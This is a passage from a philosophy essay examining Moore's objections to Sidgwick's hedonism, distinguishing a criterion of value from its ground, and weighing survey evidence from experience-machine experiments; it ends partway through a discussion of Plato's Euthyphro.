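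Hsieh also describes an experiment by van Osselaer, Alba and Manchanda (2004), in which two airlines required the same purchases and gave the same total points for the same reward. They differed only in when they awarded the points. A majority of people chose the airline that gave more points for the first purchase, even though they knew the totals were equal.

These experiments support Mill's observation that people sometimes pursue a means further than its usefulness warrants, but they don't show that the means had become part of anyone's happiness. Mill's shopkeeper had decades to form his attachment, whereas the students had just learned what their points were for. They also exchanged the points for ice cream, while a miser would rather keep his money. It seems more likely that the larger number caught their attention than that they had come to love points.

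The choices also don't show whether people desire only pleasure. A defender of Mill could say that the students found the thought of 100 points more pleasant than the thought of 60, so they desired what pleased them. But unless someone measures the pleasure separately from the choice, this explanation would fit any choice. Even if the thought was pleasant, Moore would ask whether the students wanted the pleasure or whether it only made them want the points.

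Management research describes another way a means can replace an end. Suppose a company wants loyal customers and tracks loyalty with a satisfaction survey. A manager may start to treat a high score as loyalty itself, and choose a plan that raises the score over one that would keep more customers. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler call this *surrogation*. Their experiments in *Lost in Translation* (2012) indicate that people in the role of managers surrogate less when their pay depends on several measures of a strategic goal rather than one. In a second paper (2013), they report less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy.

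A manager who raises the score only because she is paid for it need not be surrogating, since she may know that the score and loyalty differ. Surrogation is a confusion about what the score represents, so it should weaken if a manager learns that customers with high scores are leaving. Mill's miser knows what his coins would buy and prefers to keep them, so he is not confused in this way.

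## Moore's argument that a good criterion need not be the good

Moore thought that Henry Sidgwick, a hedonist who had taught him at Cambridge, had avoided Mill's mistakes. Sidgwick agreed that people desire things besides pleasure, and he saw that anyone who ranks pleasures by quality as well as quantity has stopped being a hedonist. Moore also credited him with recognising that nobody can deduce hedonism from anything else. If pleasure alone is good as an end, people can see this only by thinking carefully about the claim itself.

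### Sidgwick's two appeals

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick tried to persuade people who count happiness as one ultimate good among several, alongside knowledge, beauty, freedom and virtue. He described their view sympathetically. A man may prefer knowing the truth to half-relying on popular fictions, even if the truth is more painful, and he may prefer freedom in poverty to a life of luxurious servitude. Sidgwick noticed that the man who chose truth would think he had chosen wrongly if he later learned that his "truth" was false. Since the discovery couldn't change what it had been like to believe it, he must have wanted not just a state of mind but a certain relation between his mind and the facts.

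In his main argument, Sidgwick asks readers to consider whether such a relation is worth having for its own sake, apart from the feelings that accompany and result from it. When he did this himself, in what Butler called a cool hour, he found that he could justify the importance of knowledge or beauty only by the happiness they bring to sentient beings.

Sidgwick then appealed to common sense, meaning the ordinary moral judgements of mankind. People seem to praise knowledge, beauty and the rest "roughly speaking, in proportion" to how much pleasure they produce. He thought this was obvious for beauty. He also thought it paradoxical to suppose that people would still want any degree of freedom if they were certain it did nothing for the general happiness.

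Knowledge is a harder case because people respect some research that has no apparent use. Sidgwick answered that discoveries that seemed useless have often turned out to be useful, that curiosity is an innocent pleasure, and that the habit of inquiry tends to yield useful knowledge. When someone seriously challenges a branch of research, as critics of vivisection had recently done, both sides usually argue about its benefits and the suffering it causes. People also admire virtue, but they think someone has gone too far if he cultivates it so fanatically that happiness suffers.

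Sidgwick admitted that this second argument "cannot be made completely cogent", because several cultivated people judge that knowledge and art are ends apart from the pleasure they give. He also admitted that most people dislike the idea that happiness is the only ultimate end, and he tried to explain why. The word "pleasure" makes them think of the coarser pleasures. When they hear that happiness is the only good, they imagine each person pursuing his own happiness. And people tend to be happier if they care about truth or beauty for its own sake, so even a hedonist has a reason to encourage this.

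Sidgwick ended by challenging anyone who values truth and beauty as well as happiness to explain how to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. He could not find a systematic answer that he thought deserved serious consideration. Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, doubts that hedonism has much of an advantage here, because Sidgwick conceded that pleasures are hard to compare. Moore answered that philosophers had no right to assume that the truth about value would be systematic.

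### From praise to a criterion

Moore answers the argument from common sense in a single paragraph of *Hedonism*. For the sake of argument, he grants reasoning that goes roughly like this.

1. People praise things roughly in proportion to the pleasure that those things produce.
2. Their judgements of this sort are on the whole correct.
3. So whatever produces more pleasure is, on the whole, better.
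4. The right act is the one that produces the most good.
5. So the act that produces the most pleasure is the right one, and pleasure is a good criterion of right action.

Moore thought it extremely difficult to find out whether people do praise things in this way. Neither philosopher would have disputed the fourth step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Principia Ethica* treats it as true by definition. Moore kept the principle but gave up the definition after Bertrand Russell pointed out that "we ought to do what will produce the most good" means more than "what will produce the most good will produce the most good". Since the first step contains the word "roughly", the conclusion should strictly be that the most pleasant option is usually right, but this makes little difference to the argument.

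Sidgwick needed the further conclusion that pleasure is the only thing good as an end, and Moore denied that this follows. The greatest quantity of pleasure might, "under actual conditions", come with the greatest quantity of other goods. People who chose the most pleasant option would then also get the most knowledge, friendship and beauty, and their choice would be right partly for that reason. Moore conceded that this would be a strange coincidence, but he did not think its strangeness justified concluding that pleasure is the sole good.

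He also thought that Sidgwick's examples supported a weaker claim than the first step, namely that people do not call a thing good unless it yields more pleasure than pain. Suppose three lines of research add 1, 5 and 9 units of pleasure, and people admire the first most, but they condemn a fourth that causes more pain than pleasure. Pleasure then determines whether they approve of a line of research but not how much they admire it. The dispute over vivisection and the case of the moral fanatic both fit this pattern. Skelton adds that Moore could have gone further, because even if pleasure limits the pursuit of other goods, it doesn't follow that those goods are means to pleasure. For example, a family that refuses any holiday that would put it in debt does not go on holiday in order to stay solvent.

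How pleasant a state is also differs from how much pleasure it leads to. An evening learning irregular verbs may be duller than an evening of cards and still produce more pleasure over a lifetime. Sidgwick claimed only that people's praise follows the total pleasure, including later effects. Moore replied that if we ask people which states are better in themselves, leaving later effects aside, they rank many less pleasant states above more pleasant ones. Sidgwick could answer that they are mistaking what is useful for what is good as an end. But this would weaken his argument, since he would be correcting the judgements he had offered as evidence.

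### When the ranking by pleasure fails

Even if pleasure is perfectly proportional to value, that does not prove anything about what is good. Suppose a town council has inherited some money, and the value of each way of spending it is *P* + 2*K*, where *P* is the pleasure it produces and *K* is the knowledge. At first the council can choose a reading room, a library or a course of public lectures, each of which produces exactly as much knowledge as pleasure. Later it can also choose a museum or a harmless drug that makes people cheerful but teaches them nothing.

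| Option | Pleasure | Knowledge | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Library | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Public lectures | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Drug (later) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Museum (later) | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Among the first three options, *K* equals *P*, so the value is always 3*P*. A councillor who ranks them by pleasure will always get the order right. Value is also exactly proportional to pleasure, which is more than Sidgwick claimed for the real world. Yet two thirds of each option's value comes from knowledge. Since the value is also always 3*K*, a colleague who believed that only knowledge is good could point to an equally exact proportion.

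If the councillor keeps ranking by pleasure when the new options are added, he will put the drug first, with 10 units of pleasure, and the museum second, with 6. But the museum is worth 18, and the drug is worth only 10, less than the lectures. The museum fits the pattern of the older options, so only the drug breaks it.

Ranking by pleasure can still pick the better option when the pattern is broken. If one option has *p* more units of pleasure than another but *k* fewer units of knowledge, its value is higher by *p* − 2*k*. The ranking is therefore wrong only when the loss of knowledge is more than half the gain in pleasure. Compared with the library, the drug gives 7 more units of pleasure and 3 fewer of knowledge, so it is better by one unit. Compared with the museum, it gives 4 more units of pleasure and 6 fewer of knowledge, so it is worse by eight.

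Moore might not have chosen knowledge for this example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Principia Ethica* gives knowledge little or no value in itself and treats it mainly as a component of the appreciation of beauty. The formula also adds values together, which is not generally valid under Moore's principle of organic wholes. But neither point affects the argument, which needs only some second good that happens to rise and fall with pleasure.

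### Sign, reason and necessity

In his shorter 1912 book *Ethics*, Moore separated these ideas more carefully than he had in 1903. He set out a hedonistic form of utilitarianism, which he did not accept, as a series of increasingly strong claims. The three main claims follow.

1. Producing the most pleasure is always a sign of right action. Every right act produces at least as much pleasure as anything else the person could have done, and no wrong act does.
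2. Right acts are right *because* they produce the most pleasure.
3. This would be so in any conceivable universe.

Even the weakest of these claims is stronger than Moore's concession to Sidgwick that the most pleasure "generally" comes with the most of other goods. The weakest claim allows no exceptions, and it covers every act that anyone has been or will be able to choose, whether or not they choose it. If a council will one day be able to buy the cheerful drug, and the museum would be the right choice, the claim is already false. Pleasure could still be a reliable guide for every council until then.

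Moore thought that many people would accept the first claim and hesitate over the second. Someone may agree that a wrongful murder always leaves people less happy than some other action would have, and still deny that this is what makes it wrong.

The two claims differ on whether an act would still be right if it produced the same pleasure but had different other effects. If an act is right because it produces the most pleasure, it would be right whatever its other effects. If the pleasure is only a sign that the act is right, the act might be right partly because of its other effects, and without them it could be wrong.

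Suppose the council has only its first three options and chooses the lectures. A hedonist and a believer in the formula *P* + 2*K* both approve. Now imagine that the lectures were just as enjoyable but taught nobody anything. They still produce 5 units of pleasure, more than either alternative, so the hedonist still approves. But their value by the formula falls from 15 to 5, below the library's 9, so the believer in the formula must now say that choosing them would be wrong.

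In Moore's own example, someone must create one of two universes. The inhabitants of one could enjoy only the lowest bodily pleasures, while those of the other could enjoy the highest intellectual and artistic ones, but the universe of bodily pleasures would contain slightly more pleasure. Anyone who holds the second claim must say that it would be this person's duty to create the universe of bodily pleasures. Someone who holds only the first claim need not say this, because that claim concerns acts that people can do, and nobody can create a universe.

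This test works only if "because" introduces the whole reason. We say that a match lit because someone struck it, even though it also had to be dry. In the same loose way, a pluralist might say that the council was right to fund the lectures because people enjoyed them, meaning that this was one of the reasons. Moore avoids the difficulty by stating explicitly that he means the rightness of an act does not depend at all on its effects other than pleasure. The test also doesn't settle which answer to give, since a determined hedonist can accept that the universe of bodily pleasures is the better one. And if two features could not be separated even in imagination, the test could not be applied to them.

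The third claim is stronger because the second might hold only under certain conditions. Someone might think that pleasure makes acts right only because all conscious beings happen to desire it. On this view, producing the most pleasure would not make an act right in a universe where nobody wanted pleasure. This person accepts the second claim about our universe, since pleasure is still the feature that makes acts right here, but rejects the third. On the theory that Moore describes, the link between pleasure and rightness holds in every conceivable universe, just as twice two would always make four.

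### Is this a confusion of means and end?

Early in *Hedonism*, Moore says that readers must avoid the naturalistic fallacy and keep means and ends apart. He later accuses hedonists of confusing means and ends in several places. But Sidgwick's mistake in inferring that pleasure is the only good is not well described as that confusion, and Moore does not call it one in the paragraph about the criterion.

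In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore explained how a means differs from a part. Both may be necessary for something good, but a means is necessary only because of the laws of nature. If those laws were different, the same good could exist without it. A part is necessary because the whole includes it, so that whole could not exist without it under any laws of nature.

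By this definition, the charge fits what Mill said about money, at least if happiness is a feeling. It fits Moore's discussion of consciousness less well. Moore quotes a dialogue from Plato's *Philebus*, in which Protarchus says he would need nothing else if he could enjoy the greatest pleasures all his life. Socrates replies that without intelligence, memory or true opinion, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself or remember that he ever had, and would be living the life of an oyster. Protarchus has no answer to this. Moore concludes that pleasure without consciousness of it would be comparatively worthless, and so hedonists are wrong if they say that pleasure itself is the only good.

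Moore blames this error on the confusion of means and end. Hedonists suppose that pleasure always comes with consciousness, and infer that it makes no difference which of the two they call good. But consciousness might accompany every pleasure without helping to cause it. Moore says that if pleasure alone is the end, we must call consciousness a mere means to it even if the two are inseparable. This stretches "means" well beyond his own definition, which covers only what is necessary merely because of the laws of nature. Something inseparable from pleasure does not fit that definition. He also concedes that most hedonists have meant consciousness of pleasure, so his correction matters less than it first appears.

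In *Hedonism*, Moore makes a similar complaint about the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number". If pleasure is the only good, it doesn't matter how many people enjoy it, as long as the total is the same. Having many happy people can matter to a hedonist only as the best available way to get a large total. This is at least close to what we ordinarily call a means, because the pleasure depends on the people.

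In the argument from common sense, neither pleasure nor knowledge has to be a means to the other. The council's lectures produce both. Someone who takes pleasure for the only good may understand these causes perfectly well and still be wrong about what makes the lectures valuable. If pleasure is not itself good, he has mistaken a sign of goodness for its ground. If pleasure is one good among several, he has mistaken part of the lectures' value for all of it.

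In each of Moore's uses of the phrase, two things go together so regularly that someone aiming at one will usually get the other, and he concludes that it doesn't matter which one he calls good. Moore accepted that it might not matter in practice, but he thought it mattered a great deal to anyone asking why we should want what we get. "Mistaking a criterion for a ground" describes the error about pleasure more exactly than Moore's phrase does, since a criterion need not be a means to what it indicates.

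### What the argument leaves standing

Moore is right that the conclusion does not follow, because the council's first three options are a coherent case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If the townspeople praise each option in proportion to its value, they also praise it in proportion to the pleasure it produces. Their judgements are correct, and the option that produces the most pleasure is always the right choice. But the example defines value so that pleasure is not the only good.

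This does not show that hedonism is false. A hedonist can assign the same three options values of 1, 3 and 5, which agree just as well with what the townspeople say about which is better and by what proportion. Moore understood this, and immediately after making his objection he said that the decision must rest on Sidgwick's first argument, the appeal to intuition. He had already allowed that hedonism might be true even though his own intuition denied it. To persuade readers that hedonism is false, he relied on the isolation test.

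The objection also does little to weaken Sidgwick's position as a whole. He put the appeal to common sense second, said that it was not fully cogent, and claimed only a rough proportion. The objection would be more serious for someone who offered the proportion as a proof.

Whether pleasure is the only good does matter in practice, though. If it is, the act that produces the greatest balance of pleasure is certain to be right. But if there are other goods, someone who uses pleasure as a guide needs separate evidence that the act producing the most pleasure also produces the most of those goods. Moore says hedonists do not generally try to prove this.

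Near the end of *Hedonism*, having granted the coincidence for the sake of argument, Moore calls it "extremely doubtful" that the acts which produce the most good also produce the most pleasure. He says the arguments for it all more or less assume that whatever people now need for the greatest pleasure in the near future will always be necessary. The council's drug shows why this assumption is risky. Anyone who wanted the most pleasure had to provide knowledge too while lectures and libraries were the best sources of pleasure available, but not once the drug was invented. Moore thought pleasure of very doubtful use even as a criterion, both for this reason and because the more accurately people try to calculate pleasure, the less practical guidance they get from the calculations.

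This seems to conflict with another part of *Principia Ethica*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Moore later says the same moral rules follow from any commonly accepted theory of what is good, including hedonism and his own. T. H. Green, F. H. Bradley and J. M. E. McTaggart had also suggested that hedonism and its rivals have similar practical implications. By 1912 Moore doubted that pleasure and his other goods always go together, which the Encyclopedia considers more plausible. But the two passages of 1903 may be compatible, because one is about general rules and the other about particular acts. People who disagree about what is good can all want a rule against murder, since death ends both pleasure and knowledge, and still disagree about whether the council should buy the drug.

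## Coincidence as evidence for hedonism

Moore showed that Sidgwick's conclusion does not follow from his premises, but evidence can support a conclusion without proving it. Two unrelated illnesses could cause a patient's rash and fever, but a doctor may reasonably diagnose measles because it explains the symptoms better. Sidgwick's appeal to common sense is strongest when read as this kind of argument, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation.

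### The match as evidence

People praise things roughly in proportion to the pleasure those things produce. We should expect this if only pleasure is good and people are fairly good judges of value. But if knowledge, beauty and freedom are also good, it is not obvious why their value should be proportional to the pleasure they produce. Moore's *Hedonism* calls this a "strange coincidence".

Suppose someone initially puts the odds of hedonism being true at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Suppose also that the match between praise and pleasure is three times as likely if hedonism is true as if it is false. To account for the match, she multiplies her odds by three, which gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. She should now take hedonism much more seriously, but still think it more likely to be false than true.

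The factor of three depends on which rival theories she has in mind. Say the match has a 90% chance of occurring if hedonism is true. It might have a 10% chance on a pluralist theory with no connection between pleasure and other goods, and a 50% chance on one with such a connection. If she finds these two versions of pluralism equally plausible, the average is 30%, which gives the factor of three. If she comes to think the connected version is three times as plausible as the other, the average rises to 40%. The factor then falls to 2.25, and the chance that hedonism is true ends up at 36%. So the match supports hedonism less when pluralists can explain it better.

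Moore said that the coincidence might have other explanations, though he gave none at that point. He added that we would have a duty to accept it unexplained if intuition told us directly that pleasure is not the only good. The same arithmetic can justify this, because an intuition is also evidence. If people are six times as likely to have that intuition when hedonism is false, the odds of hedonism fall from 3:4 to 1:8, whether or not anyone has explained the coincidence. The conclusion then depends on how well pluralists can explain the coincidence and how strong the intuition is as evidence.

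### Pluralist explanations

Pleasure may be a response to value that people have already noticed. A mathematician enjoys a proof because she sees its elegance, and would enjoy it less if she thought it clumsy. Pleasure would then tend to increase with value without being what makes things good. This explains why people enjoy what they admire, but not why they would admire chemistry in proportion to the relief that painkillers give to patients who know no chemistry. Sidgwick's argument relied heavily on later benefits of this sort.

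Pleasure and other goods may also have a common cause. Peace, health and free time allow people to enjoy themselves, and also to study and make friends. A town has more pleasure, study and friendship in peacetime than during a siege, even if none of them causes the others. A common cause explains why these goods occur together across whole periods or societies, but it works less well when people can choose goods one at a time, as the council could when someone offered it the drug.

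Another explanation is that people may praise what gives them pleasure, whether or not it is good. At the beginning of his chapter, Moore observes that people find it hard to distinguish approving of a thing from being pleased with it, and that they say "I like this" when they mean "I think this good". If they often confuse the two, their praise will follow their pleasure. Sidgwick unintentionally supplies a similar explanation when he says that people talk about virtue largely to encourage it in each other. If they also want to be happy, they will tend to encourage and praise whatever makes them happy. Neither explanation requires hedonism to be true, and both cast doubt on Sidgwick's assumption that people are judging value correctly.

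### Organic wholes

Moore's principle of organic wholes suggests a further explanation. He used it against Sidgwick's first argument, in which Sidgwick attributed all the value of contemplating beauty to the pleasure because the contemplation seemed worthless without it. This follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts.

Suppose that enjoying a sunset is worth 20, seeing it without any pleasure is worth 0, and the same pleasure without any object is worth 1. If we remove the pleasure from the whole experience, we lose 20 units of value, although the pleasure is worth only 1 on its own. If we remove the sunset instead, we lose 19. The two losses add up to 39, almost twice the value of the whole experience. So we can't find out what a part is worth on its own by removing it and seeing how much value is lost.

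Moore thought that pleasure is a necessary part of most valuable wholes. That would explain why people rarely value anything that nobody enjoys, which is the weaker pattern he found in Sidgwick's examples. It does not explain why people would praise things in proportion to the pleasure they produce.

A pluralist can better explain the match between praise and pleasure by supposing that the value of an enjoyment is the amount of pleasure multiplied by the worth of what the person enjoys. For any one object, twice the pleasure would mean twice the value. If the things people commonly praise are similar in worth, praise will roughly follow pleasure. Yet pleasure taken in nothing would have no value, and pleasure taken in something bad would make matters worse. This formula is not Moore's, but it fits his view, as Skelton reports it, that loving what is bad, as cruel people do, is one of the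 great evils. I think it is the best pluralist explanation of the match, because it predicts a rough proportion without relying on luck.

### The isolation test and the two worlds

Moore considered the isolation test the only safe way to find out what something is worth in itself, and he complained that Sidgwick had applied it to contemplation but never to pleasure. He asked us to imagine a mind that is conscious of pleasure and nothing else, not even of being conscious. He was sure that nobody would think this state very desirable, however great the pleasure, and that enjoying something beautiful is immeasurably better.

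Moore adds the case of a heaven in which people contemplate nothing beautiful and love nobody, but get the greatest possible pleasure from the lowest bodily indulgence. If this heaven were attainable, Sidgwick would have to say that all human effort should aim at it, a conclusion Moore finds both false and paradoxical.

Another of Moore's cases contains no pleasure at all. Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at producing natural beauty that no human being could ever contemplate, and Moore replied that he did. He imagined one world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets in perfect proportion, and another that was a heap of filth. Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could achieve nothing better. He conceded that we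 will almost certainly never face this choice, and that the beautiful world would be better still with people to enjoy it. But if it is better than the heap of filth even without them, something other than pleasure is good as an end.

Such remote cases are a poor test of anyone's judgement. We can hardly picture an unseen mountain range without in some sense looking at it and liking what we see. Someone who tries to imagine bare pleasure may end up imagining boredom, which is unpleasant.

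Choosing the beautiful world also doesn't require giving up any pleasure. A reader who is 95% sure that hedonism is true still has a reason to choose that world, because there is a 5% chance that its beauty matters. Her choice therefore doesn't show that she believes beauty is good in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this the freebie problem and raises it against some recent thought experiments, but it applies equally to Moore's. The comparison between bare pleasure and the enjoyment of beauty has the same problem if the two contain equal amounts of pleasure. Moore's heaven avoids the problem, since anyone who rejects that heaven gives up pleasure.

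### Why a hedonist might expect these intuitions

Modern hedonists reply more generally that people would find Moore's cases convincing even if hedonism were true. If caring about truth and beauty for their own sake makes people happier, as Sidgwick thought, parents who want their children to be happy have a reason to teach them to care in this way. We would expect people raised like this to recoil from a life of bare pleasure whether or not pleasure is the only good.

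Matthew Silverstein defended a stronger version in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that pleasure determines how all our desires form, so even a preference that seems to conflict with hedonism comes from a concern for pleasure. The Encyclopedia objects that this depends on psychological hedonism, and that people who knowingly choose the less pleasant option look like counterexamples to it. Silverstein would have to say that they unconsciously desire pleasure. A more plausible account, according to the Encyclopedia, is that pleasure explains part of their reaction. People put off the dentist because the thought of going is unpleasant now, and the thought of giving up real life for a pleasant illusion may be unpleasant in the same way.

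The argument from upbringing doesn't depend on psychological hedonism. Even if the woman wants truth for its own sake, her upbringing can explain where the desire came from. This weakens the evidence against hedonism. If people would have the intuition almost as often whether or not hedonism is true, the factor of six in the earlier calculation falls towards one.

But the argument also weakens the evidence for hedonism. If parents and neighbours teach people to call things good because those things make people happy, then praise will follow pleasure regardless of what is really good. The match is then no longer surprising on a pluralist theory, so the factor of three falls towards one. A hedonist could answer that ordinary people are good judges of how much value things produce but bad judges of what that value ultimately consists of. The hedonist would then need to justify trusting the first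 kind of judgement without assuming that value is pleasure.

### The experience machine

Most experiments on such intuitions use a case Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He assumed most people would refuse to plug in for life, and took this to mean that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

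Nozick's target differs slightly from Moore's. The machine tests hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure makes a life good *for the person who lives it*, whereas Moore asked what is good without qualification. The machine also does not isolate pleasure, because it offers a rich life with many opportunities, possibly including the pursuit of truth or beauty, as Inglis (2021) points out in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*. Someone could choose to enter the machine and still agree with Moore that pleasure alone is worth little.

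Most people value contact with reality, but this does not entail that it is valuable, just as their praise of pleasant things does not entail hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore reads Nozick's experience machine argument as another inference to the best explanation, namely that people value contact with reality because it is valuable. A good enough rival explanation would undermine this argument, as it would Sidgwick's.

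Most people do refuse. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers found that 66 of 79 first-year students in New Zealand (84%) preferred reality in Nozick's version. But their explanations were often beside the point. According to the Encyclopedia, 34% of those who refused ignored the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, although the question was about what was good for themselves. Philosophers did no better in a study by Guido Löhr (2018), where failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39% of the laypeople who did.

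### Attachment to the life one has

People may also refuse because of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for the way things already are. To test for it, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, apologises because your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

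Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that De Brigard gave several versions of the experience machine scenario to groups of 24 students each. In one, the student's real life was in a maximum security prison, and 87% chose to stay in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the remaining 13% as evidence of status quo bias, but this is a weak example. A hedonist would stay to avoid an unpleasant life, and so would many people who value reality but not enough to go to prison for it.

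In another version, the student was really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and about half of the 24 students chose to stay. This is better evidence because, if life in Monaco would be more pleasant, as Weijers assumes, both pleasure and reality are reasons to leave. Something else must have kept those students there. De Brigard also tried a version that said only that life outside was nothing like the life the student had known, and 59% stayed. Basil Smith (2011) got a similar figure, 71%, from a more varied sample in two countries.

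Smith denied that this was a bias. Weijers (2019) summarises the objection in *There's No Place Like Home*: people who unplug lose their friends and familiar places, and it is rational to want to keep what one values. A widow who refuses to move to a sunnier town where she knows nobody isn't necessarily irrational. De Brigard's students could have had the same motive.

Weijers tried to eliminate the bias by asking students to choose for a stranger called Boris. Without knowing it, Boris had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither option was his status quo. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had occurred in the machine. Of roughly 80 students, about 55% said the best thing for Boris would be to choose the machine for the rest of his life, compared with 16% who chose it for themselves in Nozick's version.

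We can't attribute all of that difference of about 40 percentage points to status quo bias. Weijers made the changes in stages. Clearing up distracting features of the story added 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality added 12. Only the last change isolates the effect of the status quo. An earlier version of the same comparison also found a difference of 12 points, with 75 of 124 students choosing the machine when the stranger's past was divided and 45 of 93 when it was not. Choosing for someone else may also reduce the bias, so the experiments suggest that status quo bias accounts for between 12 and 24 points. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

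Relationships have a larger effect. In a later survey, Weijers asked 140 Americans recruited online whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them much more enjoyable lives, including contact with improved versions of their favourite people. He told them to consider only what was best for themselves, and 42% said they should accept. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% said they should accept.

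Weijers concludes that people care less about reality itself than about the people in it. But this doesn't help hedonism much. The machine offered more enjoyable company than real life did, so anyone who refused it to stay with real friends cared about more than how enjoyable the company was. Some may have been thinking of the friends they would leave behind, despite the instructions. The others' refusal suggests that they value real friendship for its own sake.

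### Equal lives and a pill

Even in the case of Boris, about 45% of the students preferred a much less enjoyable life because it was real. And the 55% who chose the machine need not have been hedonists. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that they might value both pleasure and reality but give more weight to pleasure. Suppose someone counts contact with reality as worth 3 units of pleasure. She would choose a machine life with 10 units of pleasure over a real life with 5, which she values at 8 in total. But she would choose a real life with 8 units of pleasure over the machine, because she values that life at 11.

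Rowland therefore gave 81 people he had recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three of them (90%) said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as severely flawed because participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would give. Rowland anticipated the objection. He had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself. If people had been indifferent, they should also have divided about equally between the two boxes.

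That answers the objection about the missing option well, but the freebie problem remains. Because happiness was equal, even someone who thought hedonism was probably true had a reason to choose reality. The explanations help here too, since someone who was only hedging would be unlikely to write that reality matters in itself.

Roger Crisp (2006), himself a hedonist, had described a similar pair of lives. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes important discoveries, and in the other a person has exactly the same experiences in a machine. Hedonism about well-being implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, which few readers find easy to accept. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) reply that readers prefer the first life on moral grounds, because it benefits other people. This reply is plausible for the discoveries but less plausible for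 Boris, because Rowland told people to ignore the effects on others and ask what was best for Boris.

In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. The Encyclopedia reports that the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. But the pill changes how people feel without cutting them off from reality. The result suggests that many people will accept artificial happiness if they can keep their real lives, and most pluralists could agree with them.

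Inglis came closest to testing Moore's own case. She asked people at a Chinese university to imagine a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces a constant high and no other experience. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should try to achieve. The Encyclopedia suggests that some may have pictured it as boring or disgusting, or may have objected on moral grounds to attaching everyone to the machine. Those are reasonable doubts about a single survey, but the low figure still suggests that much of the machine's appeal in other studies came from the varied life it offered, and not from pleasure alone.

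### Weighing the two inferences

The hedonist's explanations account for some of the resistance to hedonism. Status quo bias and failures of imagination clearly influence people's answers, and the very different results from similar stories are a reason to be wary of treating a single thought experiment as a refutation. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, warns that these biases can skew people's judgements without their knowing it. He concludes from the case of Boris only that, once we remove most of the bias, the machine gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

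That seems to favor hedonism a little too much, given how many people still chose reality for Boris even though it meant much less pleasure. The argument from upbringing could explain their choice, and no survey could rule it out, because it predicts that sincere people will value reality for its own sake. For the same reason, it can't show that they are mistaken.

Sidgwick's match is in a worse position as evidence. Nobody has measured it, and Moore doubted that it exists. A rough proportion is also what we should expect if pleasure is part of most valuable things, or if people praise what they have learned to like. Suppose that these explanations reduce the factor in favour of hedonism from 3 to 1.5, and that bias and upbringing reduce the factor against it from 6 to 2. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 would then end with odds of 3 to 16, or a chance of about 16%, not far below the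 20% she started with. (The multiplication also treats the praise and the intuitions as independent evidence. If the same upbringing produced both, they tell her even less.)

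## Properties that could never come apart

Moore's test of whether pleasure makes acts right, or is only a sign that they are right, requires a possible case in which one is present without the other. If two features are *coextensive* in every possible case, meaning that they always belong to exactly the same things, a mere sign would pass the test as easily as a reason. Moore's three grades of claim are a sign, a reason, and a reason in every conceivable universe. They do not include a mere sign that never fails in any universe.

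If nobody could describe even a hypothetical case where one feature is present without the other, we can ask whether a sign still differs from a ground. Plato raised a similar question about holiness.

### What the gods love

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro tells Socrates that the holy (many translators say "pious") is whatever is dear to the gods. Socrates objects that the gods quarrel, so one may love what another hates. Euthyphro then says that the holy is what all the gods love. Socrates offers no counterexample to this, but asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

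Euthyphro does not follow, so Socrates begins with a simpler example. A thing is a carried thing because someone carries it, not the other way around. In the same way, a thing is god-loved because the gods love it, and they do not love it because it is god-loved. Euthyphro accepts this. He also accepts that the gods love the holy because it is holy, and that their love does not make it holy.

Socrates now supposes that being holy and being god-loved are the same, and swaps the two expressions. "The gods love the holy because it is holy" becomes "the gods love the god-loved because it is god-loved". "The god-loved is god-loved because the gods love it" becomes "the holy is holy because the gods love it". Euthyphro has rejected both results, so being holy and being god-loved cannot be the same. Socrates complains that Euthyphro has mentioned only something that has happened to holiness, and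 has not yet told him what holiness is.

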